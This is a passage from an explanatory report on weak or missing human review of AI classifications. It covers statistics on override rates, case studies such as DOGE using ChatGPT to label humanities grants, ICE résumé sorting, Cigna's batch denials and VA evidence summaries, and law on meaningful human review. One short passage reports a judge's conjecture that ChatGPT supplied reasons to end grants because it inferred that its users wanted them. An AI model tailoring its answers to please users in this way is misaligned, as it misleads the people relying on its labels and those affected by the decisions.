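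To find clots that both the AI and the radiologist missed, specialists would have to read a random sample of the roughly 29,300 scans that both considered clear. If they read 300 and found no clots, there could still be nearly 300 undetected clots in the whole group by the rule of three, and the radiologists' true detection rate could be as low as about 90%.

The radiologists' success rate in the disagreements is also uncertain. Carey, in *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, reports an earlier version of the results from a conference in December 2024. The scans and the overall rate of agreement were the same, but the AI was right in 23% of the disagreements, not the 11% reported later. The researchers must have changed how they judged or counted some cases. They also said in 2024 that this was not a study of diagnostic accuracy and couldn't fully measure how the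 AI had influenced the radiologists, who had seen its output.

### What a low override rate can mean

The override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change, depends on both the AI and the reviewers. If an AI makes few mistakes, even a perfect reviewer will change few labels. In the table, three teams each review 10,000 labels and change 200.

| | AI's errors | Errors corrected | Right labels changed to wrong | Errors after review |
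|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate AI, careful reviewers | 200 | 190 | 10 | 20 |
| Accurate AI, careless reviewers | 200 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Inaccurate AI, trusting reviewers | 1,000 | 190 | 10 | 820 |

All three teams have an override rate of 2%. The careful reviewers removed 90% of the errors, the careless ones left as many as they found, and the trusting ones missed 80%. Only a separate measurement of the AI's errors, such as blind review of a random sample, can distinguish these teams. An override rate of zero over thousands of labels is more suspicious, but it also proves little unless someone knows how many errors the AI made.

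A high override rate is also hard to interpret. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, an AI tool and the radiologists' reports differed on at least one detail in 84% of 650 scans. A specialist who reviewed the 546 differing scans agreed with the original report in all but two. The high rate reflected the tool's poor descriptions of the nodules, and is little evidence of whether these radiologists would notice a better tool's errors.

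Even radiologists at the same hospital can agree with an AI at similar rates for different reasons. To gauge how closely radiologists looked at the AI's alerts, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded how often they moved the cursor over them. One group did so for about 8% of alerts and another for about 45%, yet both agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings. The researchers suggest that the first group mostly ignored the tool, while the second examined its findings and rejected some.

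### When deferring to the AI is rational

Following an AI is reasonable if it is more likely to be right than the reviewer is. What matters is how often each is right when they disagree. If a person's accuracy on yes-or-no labels is h, the AI's is a, and their errors are independent, then:

share of disagreements in which the AI is right = a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

If an AI is 95% accurate and a person is 90% accurate, the AI is right in 68% of their disagreements. A person with no further information about a disputed item should usually accept the AI's answer, unless one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

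How much reason a reviewer has to defer to an AI depends on the tool and the reviewer. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a preliminary study in Singapore, compared readers of different seniority with an AI. When they disagreed, the AI was right 55% of the time against consultants, 63% against senior residents and 67% against junior residents, so the junior residents had more reason to defer than the consultants did.

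Two tools for the same disease can also require opposite policies. At Northwell, the radiologists were right in most disagreements with the AI. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared an AI's findings with radiologists' reports on a different set of 3,316 scans for pulmonary embolism. The AI detected 96.8% of the clots, while the reports identified 91.6%, and the AI was right in roughly 70 of the 95 disagreements. A hospital can't know whether its AI or its radiologists are right more often when they disagree until it has checked its own results.

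People can also rely on an AI too little. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, cited by Beck and colleagues, people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when it did better than humans overall. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI is consistently better than people, it also does better alone than with them. That can happen if people overrule the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

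But a person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve the result. In the example with accuracies of 95% and 90%, at least one of the two is right on 99.5% of items. If the person could tell who was right whenever they disagreed, the pair would do far better than the AI alone. A lawyer who recognises a code name should overrule the AI on that document, and may reasonably defer to it on most others. A reviewer relies too much on the AI when they follow it despite evidence that should have changed their answer, or without looking for any.

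Deferring to the AI can also make sense for the reviewer but not for the organisation. A contract lawyer who has thousands of documents to review, and has seen most disagreements with the AI resolved in its favour, may decide to approve every label. The labels may be more accurate as a result. But the client no longer gets the second opinion on each document that it is paying for, and if the AI begins to make a new kind of mistake, nobody will notice.

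## How does human validation drop out of a workflow without notice?

The contract lawyer who approves every label still has the documents on the screen, and the client could discover the problem by rereading a sample. In other workflows, no one is in a position to notice a wrong label. Someone may have designed the process without a check, or the work may have grown beyond what the reviewers could handle. An annotator who secretly asks an LLM for the answers similarly removes a check.

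People who rely on the result often find out that validation was skipped only through a lawsuit, a leak or an audit, so the known cases are probably not typical. The facts are also much better established in some cases than in others.

| How the check disappears | Case | Basis for the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer becomes the decision | US humanities grants, 2025 | Sworn testimony, internal documents and a court ruling that the government has appealed |
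| Nobody tests a sorting step | Training of US immigration officers, 2025 | Two unnamed officials |
| Volume outgrows the reviewers | Cigna's health insurance claims, 2022 | Internal documents and former employees, cited by journalists whose account Cigna disputes |
| AI prepares the evidence for a human decision | US veterans' disability claims, 2021–2026 | Official error counts that do not show the cause |
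| Nobody records the check | AI models at the US tax agency, 2026 | An inspector general's report |

### When the AI's answer becomes the decision

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds work by historians, writers, museums and others. Expert panels, staff and an advisory council normally assess each application before the agency's chair decides. In the first three days of April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and grant recipients sued, and their lawyers obtained spreadsheets and emails and questioned officials under oath. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, by the judge in the case, Colleen McMahon (2026), gives the fullest account of this evidence.

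NEH staff did the first round of classification themselves. President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), "environmental justice" and "gender ideology". Staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable for its connection to these subjects. In March they sent the spreadsheet of ratings to Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had set up in January. Neither man had previously worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

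Fox then looked for more grants to terminate among those the staff had rated not applicable. He pasted the short description of each grant into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required a factual answer of under 120 characters that began with "Yes." or "No." and gave a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, says that Fox submitted 1,162 descriptions (ACLS, 2026). Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC*, counts 1,163 and reports that ChatGPT flagged 1,057 (91%). McMahon also gives 1,057, but as the total number of grants that DOGE terminated as DEI. She cites evidence about the staff's ratings as well as ChatGPT's answers, so the number that ChatGPT flagged may be somewhat different.

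The prompt made a high figure likely. Fox did not define DEI, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" meant that even a faint connection could count. ChatGPT also had only a summary of each project, without the application or the experts' assessments. It flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany because the project celebrated the period's architecture and culture. It flagged a museum's new heating and air-conditioning system because better preservation would give "diverse audiences" more access to the collection. Rogelberg found 11 grants for such equipment in the spreadsheet. ChatGPT had flagged two of them, so similar projects received different labels.

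McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons to end grants because it inferred that the two men wanted them. That is conjecture, and the words "at all" may be enough to explain its answers.

Fox already had human labels to compare with ChatGPT's. The staff had rated these grants not applicable, and ChatGPT's labels disagreed with theirs about nine times out of ten. Part of the gap arose because the staff were looking for grants that promoted DEI, while ChatGPT was asked to find any relation to it. Even so, a disagreement this large was a reason to read some of the applications. A specialist could have estimated the share of wrong labels to within about 10 percentage points by reading 100 randomly chosen applications from those ChatGPT flagged.

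Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox read the description column, the amount of each grant and how much money remained. They did not open the applications or the projects' websites. They hardly had time to, since they first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March and the termination notices began to go out on 1 April, less than three weeks later. Even if they had split the 1,162 applications between them and spent 20 minutes on each, the reading would have taken almost five weeks of full-time work.

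Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a single list, which marked each grant "Yes" or "No" and gave a short "DEI Rationale". ACLS notes that he marked every grant the staff had flagged as involving DEI, which removed the staff's distinctions between weak and strong connections. The list then went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair.

McDonald testified that he did not know ChatGPT had been used, and that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to terminate. He did notice that some of the reasons were poor, and on 1 April he wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a grant when the stated rationale itself showed no DEI component. In the same email he conceded, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, so the one person known to have questioned the labels before the terminations could not change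 the outcome.

Grants could also be cancelled when ChatGPT answered "No". DOGE's lists of grants to cancel contained about 1,477 entries, roughly 420 more than the 1,057 that it terminated as DEI. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh also wanted to end grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities. More accurate labels would have removed the pretext for many terminations but would not necessarily have saved the grants.

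### Who believed that a person had decided

DOGE staff wrote the letters to recipients, typed McDonald's signature at the end and sent them from an address outside the NEH. In one version, they wrote that the recipient's grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms. McMahon found that the terminations were not based on any such finding about individual recipients. A scholar who read the letter would reasonably have thought that the head of the agency, or someone working for him, had examined the grant and found a breach.

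The court also lacked the facts at first. The government filed 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, and none mentioned keyword searches or generative AI. After McMahon ordered it to supplement the record and allowed the plaintiffs to investigate, it produced about 3,700 more. She concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for documents in good faith. Without the lawsuit, the recipients might never have learned about the prompt.

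The evidence shows that Fox and Cavanaugh left out a human check from the start and put speed first. Cavanaugh called their messages to McDonald about pressure from above a "time pressure tactic" and said the White House had not applied any pressure. Nobody told McDonald about ChatGPT, but the evidence does not show that anyone set out to hide it.

### The ruling and the appeal

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs, holding that the terminations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment and that DOGE had no legal authority to carry them out. She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had undertaken "any meaningful review" of whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. That he never overrode ChatGPT in this way proves little by itself, but many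 of the reasons were visibly weak, and a reader who knew nothing about the humanities could have questioned the one about air conditioning.

WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the government defended the terminations as a lawful way to carry out the president's directives and reduce spending. The government also argued that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step", and that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

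Fox testified that he agreed with some of the labels, including the one for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. But he said this in January 2026, when lawyers showed him particular grants, so it is weak evidence that he had considered each label about ten months earlier.

Careful human review would not have made the terminations lawful, because McMahon objected to the criterion and to the people who applied it. She therefore did not rule on how thoroughly an agency must check an AI's labels when the agency has the authority to act and uses a lawful criterion.

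The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but not to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The government appealed on 6 July, and ACLS told its members that the ruling remains binding during the appeal. A higher court may disagree about the law, but it is unlikely to change the account of how ChatGPT was used, since the government has admitted the prompt and the missing definition.

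### When nobody tests a sorting step

An organisation may check its important decisions carefully but not test the sorting step that determines who makes them or which procedure applies. Sorting looks like administration, so it can easily end up with no one responsible for it.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reportedly had this problem in autumn 2025, while trying to hire 10,000 officers by the end of the year. Recruits who had worked as law enforcement officers took a four-week online course, while the others attended an eight-week course in person at a federal academy in Georgia. Two unnamed officials told NBC News that ICE used an AI tool to sort recruits into these groups by scanning their résumés. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* reports that the tool put applicants on the short course if their résumé contained the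 word "officer". Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE hires being deployed while undertrained* gives the example of a "compliance officer", who makes sure a company follows its rules. Some applicants had only written that they hoped to become an ICE officer.

The officials said the tool had flagged most of the new applicants as experienced officers, and that ICE discovered the mistake more than a month into its hiring drive. ICE then began reviewing résumés by hand and recalled recruits for the full course. The officials did not know how many people had received the wrong training or how many had already begun making arrests. They also said that field offices train officers further before sending them out, and that the affected recruits had probably received this training. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, did not comment.

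This account comes from two officials whom NBC did not name, and no public document confirms it. Neither is reported to have said whether anyone tested the tool before ICE used it. If their account is right, any test must have been very poor. Even if only one in five of the recruits on the short course had no police experience, a person who read 20 of their résumés, chosen at random, would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake.

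Complaints were unlikely to reveal this kind of error. An experienced police officer whom the tool sent to Georgia for eight weeks would have objected, but a compliance officer who got a shorter course at home had little reason to. The field offices had no obvious reason to question the sorting either, because they presumably took a recruit's place on the short course to mean that somebody had confirmed their police experience.

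The reports describe a careless omission under pressure to hire, and contain no evidence that ICE deliberately sent inexperienced people on the short course. The tool may have been closer to a keyword search than to an LLM, but either way a person would need only the résumés and the tool's labels to find the error.

### When volume outgrows the reviewers

A check can also shrink without anyone deciding to remove it. The time available for each item is:

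seconds per item = reviewers × working seconds per day / items per day

If 5,000 items arrive each day and two reviewers each read for seven hours, they have about ten seconds per item. That might be enough to spot a photograph in the wrong category, but not to read a job application or a medical claim. If each item needs two minutes, the organisation would need 24 reviewers.

Suppose a workflow starts with 400 items a day, which gives the reviewers about two minutes for each. If the volume grows by 10% a month, they lose about 11 seconds per item in the first month and slightly less each month after that. After 27 months, the volume passes 5,000 items a day and the reviewers have about ten seconds for each, which few organisations would have planned. No one has cancelled the review, and the written procedure may still say that a person reviews every item. The reviewers know that this is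 no longer true in any useful sense, but the managers and customers who read the procedure may not.

The same two people could still do useful checks at the higher volume by reading a random sample. At two minutes per item, they could together read 420 items a day, more than the 385 needed to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points. The organisation would then have to tell people that it checks only a sample, and many customers who were promised an individual review would object.

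The best-known example of review at implausible speed comes from American health insurance, before LLMs were in wide use. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes PxDx, a system that compared the procedure on a claim with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that the insurer Cigna did not accept. Cigna's doctors then signed off the denials in batches. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

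At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours, compared with the 10,000 hours they would have taken at two minutes each. A doctor had signed each denial, so patients could easily have believed that a doctor had considered their case. State regulators may have believed it too, since many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, and that the system runs after treatment, so nobody is refused care. It also said that the system matches codes and does not use AI. The case is relevant even if that is true, because the doubtful part was the human signature. Cigna's strongest argument is that a doctor may add little when a claim fails a simple rule about codes. But an insurer that holds this view could say openly that it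 applies the rule automatically, rather than have a doctor sign.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some claims and let others go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the facts the plaintiffs allege are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

Nobody chose ten-second reviews in the invented workflow, but batch approval was part of the design at Cigna, if the documents and the former employees are right, and the company presumably knew how fast its doctors were working. An outsider who sees only the average time per item can't tell whether reviews gradually got faster or were deliberately made fast, and would need old staffing plans, targets or emails to find out.

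### When AI prepares the evidence for a human decision

A person can also make every decision carefully and still not check the AI, if the AI selects the evidence. The person then catches mistakes in reasoning, but has no way to notice a document missing from the summary.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays compensation to former members of the armed forces for injuries and illnesses connected to their service.

 

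Since December 2021, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used a tool called Automated Decision Support, which collects a veteran's medical and service records, scans them for keywords and data, and writes a summary. It also checks whether the claim is ready for a decision, and orders a medical examination if it finds too little evidence. A human rater then uses the summary as a reference when deciding how severe the condition is, whether it results from military service, and how much the veteran should receive.

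In November 2026 The Beam, an investigative newsroom at Arizona State University, reported on the tool, and the broadcaster KSL also carried the story. The law requires the VA to help veterans gather evidence for their claims, and the department counts how often it fails to do so.

| | Fiscal year 2021 | Fiscal year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in gathering evidence | More than 66,000 | More than 329,000 |
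| Share of higher-level reviews that sent the decision back | About 23% | 35% |

The first column covers the last year before the VA began using the tool. Its use has grown steadily, from nearly 300,000 claim decisions in 2023 to 50,000 a month by April 2026, and the VA plans to apply it to 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

These figures show a correlation. The VA does not separate human errors from the tool's errors, and many other things changed over the five years. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, told The Beam there was no evidence that the tool was causing errors. He attributed the increase to the number of denials that veterans took to higher-level review, which quadrupled between 2020 and 2026.

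Slaven's explanation could account for much of the increase. Errors rose about fivefold, while the share of reviews that sent a decision back rose by a factor of about 1.5. If each returned decision contained as many errors as before, the number of reviews must have more than tripled, which alone would have produced most of the additional errors. But more reviews would not by themselves raise the share that succeed. Veterans may have become better at choosing which denials to contest, or the decisions may have become worse. When The Beam asked Slaven about the rising share, he did not address it.

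The VA also cites its overall accuracy rate, which Margarita Devlin, a senior official, told Congress in April 2026 was close to 94%, the highest in two years but still below the department's target of 96%. That figure comes from a sample of both approved and denied claims, while the error count includes only errors in decisions that veterans contested. Accuracy across all claims could therefore improve while the contested decisions got worse. Neither measure compares claims that went through the tool with similar claims that did not.

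Individual cases provide more direct evidence, although they cannot show how common the problem is. In 2025 the board that hears veterans' appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's treatment records. The VA had denied the veteran's asthma claim without an examination. In a 2024 case, an automated system had failed to identify relevant evidence about a veteran's hearing loss. Employees at three regional offices also told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details.

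Careful raters may not help, as an invented example shows. Suppose in 100 of every 1,000 claims the tool leaves out a record that would have changed the decision. If raters open the full file for one claim in five, they will find about 20 of the missing records and decide the other 80 claims on incomplete evidence. An auditor who rereads only the summaries will conclude that the raters decided those 80 claims correctly.

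The VA can truthfully tell veterans that a person decides every claim. A veteran may take this to mean that a person has also read the medical records, which may or may not be true. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the VA meant for raters to stop reading them. If raters now read less of the records, the more likely cause is that a convenient summary made reading them seem unnecessary.

### When nobody records the check

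Sometimes an organisation says that people carried out a check but has no record of it. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found an example in September 2026. IRS managers told the auditors that staff had checked whether the data for the agency's high-impact AI models were accurate and suitable. *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that only one of five cases had documents describing the testing. The managers agreed that better records would probably help them manage risks, but they had not made record-keeping a priority.

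The report concerns checks on the data that go into a model, not the review of individual outputs. It also does not show that the IRS skipped any checks, because staff can test something properly without writing it down. The managers may have been right, but nobody outside the team could confirm it, and neither could a new manager after the people who did the work had left.

A team can easily miss a check if nobody recorded what the previous one covered. Suppose an analyst tests a model's data in the first year, finds no serious problem and tells a manager, who enters "data checked" on a form. The next year the data come from a different source, and the analyst has moved to another job. The new team assumes the check has been done and copies the entry from the old form. Nobody has lied, but the form now records a check that nobody made on the current data. A record of what the analyst tested,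 and when, would have made the mistake much easier to see.

A general statement that checks took place can also hide how small the checks were, as LinkedIn's did in *Schulte*. The IRS accepted the inspector general's recommendations and said it had already adopted standard procedures for assessing and documenting data quality.

### AI in freedom-of-information requests

US agencies are starting to use AI to handle requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), where the people affected would find it unusually hard to notice a missing check. Under FOIA, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. Officials search for the relevant documents and redact (black out) whatever the law allows or requires them to withhold, such as private medical details.

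Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, warned in September that agencies might end up withholding even more. Two months later, Robles (2026), in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*, reported that the Department of Health and Human Services was testing AI for FOIA requests. The department says it wants a more efficient and responsive programme. These are only plans and early tests, so it is too soon to say whether, or how thoroughly, officials will check the AI's work once its use becomes routine.

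The risk depends on what officials read. An official who examines only the redactions an AI proposes can reverse the unjustified ones, but will not see the passages the AI wrongly left visible.

Wrongly releasing text is more likely to be discovered than wrongly redacting it. If the agency releases someone's medical details, that person may find out and complain. But a requester can't tell whether a black box covers a secret or a harmless paragraph, and has to argue any appeal without having read the text. Officials are also more likely to get into trouble for releasing a secret than for withholding too much, so an official in a hurry has little reason to reverse a redaction the AI proposed.

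## What does the law count as meaningful human review?

An official who approves an AI's redactions without reading the page has only formally taken part in the decision. Sometimes the legal test is whether the official's involvement was real, and the result can determine the affected person's rights. Most of the rules come from data-protection law, which covers decisions about people, and from newer laws on AI. They offer little guidance on lawsuits, where courts and the parties decide how much to check and disclose.

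### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

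An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include letting the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. It must also give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Article 22 does not apply if a person really takes part in the decision, so organisations have a reason to place an employee at the end of an automated process and call the decision human. Europe's data-protection regulators anticipated this in guidelines adopted in 2018. They count a reviewer only if that person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the automated result, with no real influence on it, does not count.

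A job description and a training record can prove that a reviewer has authority and competence. Proving that the reviewer considered the data requires a record for each file, which few organisations keep.

### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

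The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. It held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency has already made an automated decision by calculating it. Article 22 then applies to the agency even if a bank employee signs the refusal.

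The judges wanted to close a gap that would have existed if the bank alone had counted as making the decision. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation has to comply even if nobody complains.

The same reasoning could apply to AI classification. A company that ranks job applicants for employers may itself be making decisions about them if the employers almost never interview anyone with a low rank. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal blog, points out that the result depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score. If banks relied on it less, the same score might not count as a decision.

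The judges did not say what percentage counts as "almost all", and a high rate of agreement doesn't always mean heavy reliance. Suppose two bank clerks each agree with the score on 97% of applications. One reads the file first and reaches the same answer because the unpaid debts are obvious. The other copies the score unless a manager objects. Only the second clerk draws strongly on the score. To tell the two clerks apart, an outsider would have to see what each decides without it.

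The ruling also concerned separate companies. A single organisation that both sorts the files and makes the decisions can explain both steps, which weakens that reason for treating the sorting as a decision. A court might instead examine whether the organisation's own reviewer had any real influence.

### The UK's test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 substituted Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, calls this a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions,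 provided they tell people and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The same test applies to police and prosecutors under a separate provision, *Automated processing and significant decisions* (2018). The Act does not define "meaningful", so its interpretation depends heavily on guidance from the regulator, the ICO, which published a draft in March 2026.

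The UK regulator's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) lists five things a reviewer should do or have. The reviewer should assess the decision when the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. They should also have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. The organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement.

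The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision, before it takes effect. The ICO says that spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. In the earlier example of 5,000 items a day, two people could estimate the error rate well by reading a random sample of 420. But if the items were job applications, the other 4,580 decisions would still legally be solely automated.

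The draft may also leave a gap. The ICO says a system makes no decision of its own when it applies a simple rule that a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. On this reading, the provisions might not cover a tool that sorts résumés by whether they contain the word "officer", although such a crude rule can do as much harm as a bad AI model.

In *Human review*, its separate material for auditors, the ICO says that reviewers need the knowledge, experience, authority and independence to challenge the AI, enough influence to affect senior managers' decisions, and a manageable caseload. It does not say how many cases a day are manageable. The ICO also expects organisations to log each override with the reasons for it.

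Practice seems to fall well short of this. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO Publishes Guidance Regarding Regulatory Expectations*. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also refers to "inconsistent implementation" of meaningful involvement.

A token human review can leave an applicant worse off than a decision the employer admits was automated. An applicant rejected by an admittedly automated decision can demand that a person look at the case. But if the employer says a person already has, the applicant must first show that the review was a formality, usually without access to any record of it.

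### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some systems even when a person makes the final decision. It divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's main duty is to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use (the current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*).

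The design has to allow the person in charge to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system

Article 26, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14(5), as reprinted by DATUREX, also requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. A law may waive this second requirement for police and border authorities.

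None of this specifies how much time a reviewer needs or what share of errors they should catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system well enough.

The paper also predicts that regulators will find compliance complex to test. Awareness may not be enough, since even the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial did worse when the advice was wrong.

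### Which systems count as high-risk, and from when

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. The National Law Review's summary includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also lists migration and access to essential services. A tool that filters job applications or assesses claims for public benefits would normally count as high-risk, but one that finds relevant emails for a company's lawyers, or studies for a systematic review, normally would not.

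The Act makes an exception for systems that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. Its preamble gives the example of a system that sorts incoming documents into categories. The exception does not cover systems that profile people, so an agency could probably rely on it for an AI that sorts letters by subject, but not for one that predicts which claimants are dishonest.

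These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
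| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A system counts as older if the provider put the first unit of that model on the market before the relevant date in the first two rows. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 and not be subject to these duties, if the provider first sold the model in 2027 and has not significantly changed it.

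The amendment does not change Articles 14 and 26, but it softens a general duty to train staff in the use of AI, and organisations no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. It also requires the European Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, and these could eventually explain what "necessary support" means.

### Two Californian rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the rules differ by state and industry. A California law in force since January 2025, SB 1120, prohibits health insurers from letting AI or other software deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

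The law therefore specifies who must decide and what they must consider, but not how long the review should take or how an insurer should prove that it happened. Even so, a doctor could hardly consider a medical history in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each claim. An insurer that denied care as medically unnecessary in this way would probably break the law, whether or not its software was AI.

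California's privacy regulator has gone further and defined human involvement. Under rules approved in September 2025, the person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. From January 2027, businesses that use AI for decisions such as hiring or lending and can't meet all three conditions will have extra duties, such as giving people notice. The definition is close to the ICO's and also sets no minimum time for review.

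### An officer who changes two files in 400

Suppose an AI sorts benefit claims into "pay" and "refuse". A trained officer with the power to override it signs off 400 files a day and changes the AI's decision on two of them. If she works seven hours, she has an average of 63 seconds per file.

| Question | What the facts show | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Can she change the outcome? | Yes, on paper | Whether her managers accept overrides, and whether she acts before the decision takes effect |
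| Is she competent? | She has been trained | Whether the training covered this system's usual errors |
| Does she consider the relevant data? | Unknown | Whether she opens the claim or reads only the AI's summary |
| Does a person review every claim? | Unknown | Whether the agency decides other claims without her |
| Does the AI determine the result? | She follows it in 99.5% of cases | What she decides on a random sample without seeing its label |

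She passes the tests of formal authority and training. Under the AI Act, the agency would also have to show that she has the necessary support, which should include enough time. A minute may be enough to compare a claimant's declared income with a legal limit, but it isn't enough to read 30 pages of medical evidence. Her time per claim could also vary widely around the average. If she spends ten minutes on each of 22 difficult claims, she has about 32 seconds for each of the others.

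The two changes alone are weak evidence of how carefully the officer reviewed the files. An officer might change few files because the AI made few errors, or because they trusted a poor AI and missed its errors.

If the reviewer reads each file and reaches her own conclusion, the AI's label doesn't determine the result, however often she agrees with it. Her 99.5% agreement rate therefore doesn't settle the matter against the agency under *OQ v Land Hessen*, even though 99.5% is surely "almost all cases".

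Only the agency can supply most of the missing facts. The CJEU noted that an organisation must be able to show that it processes personal data lawfully. If the agency has no record of which files she opened and has never tested her decisions, that should count against the agency, not the claimant. On the facts given, the agency has not shown that her review is meaningful.

### Can a legal requirement make oversight work?

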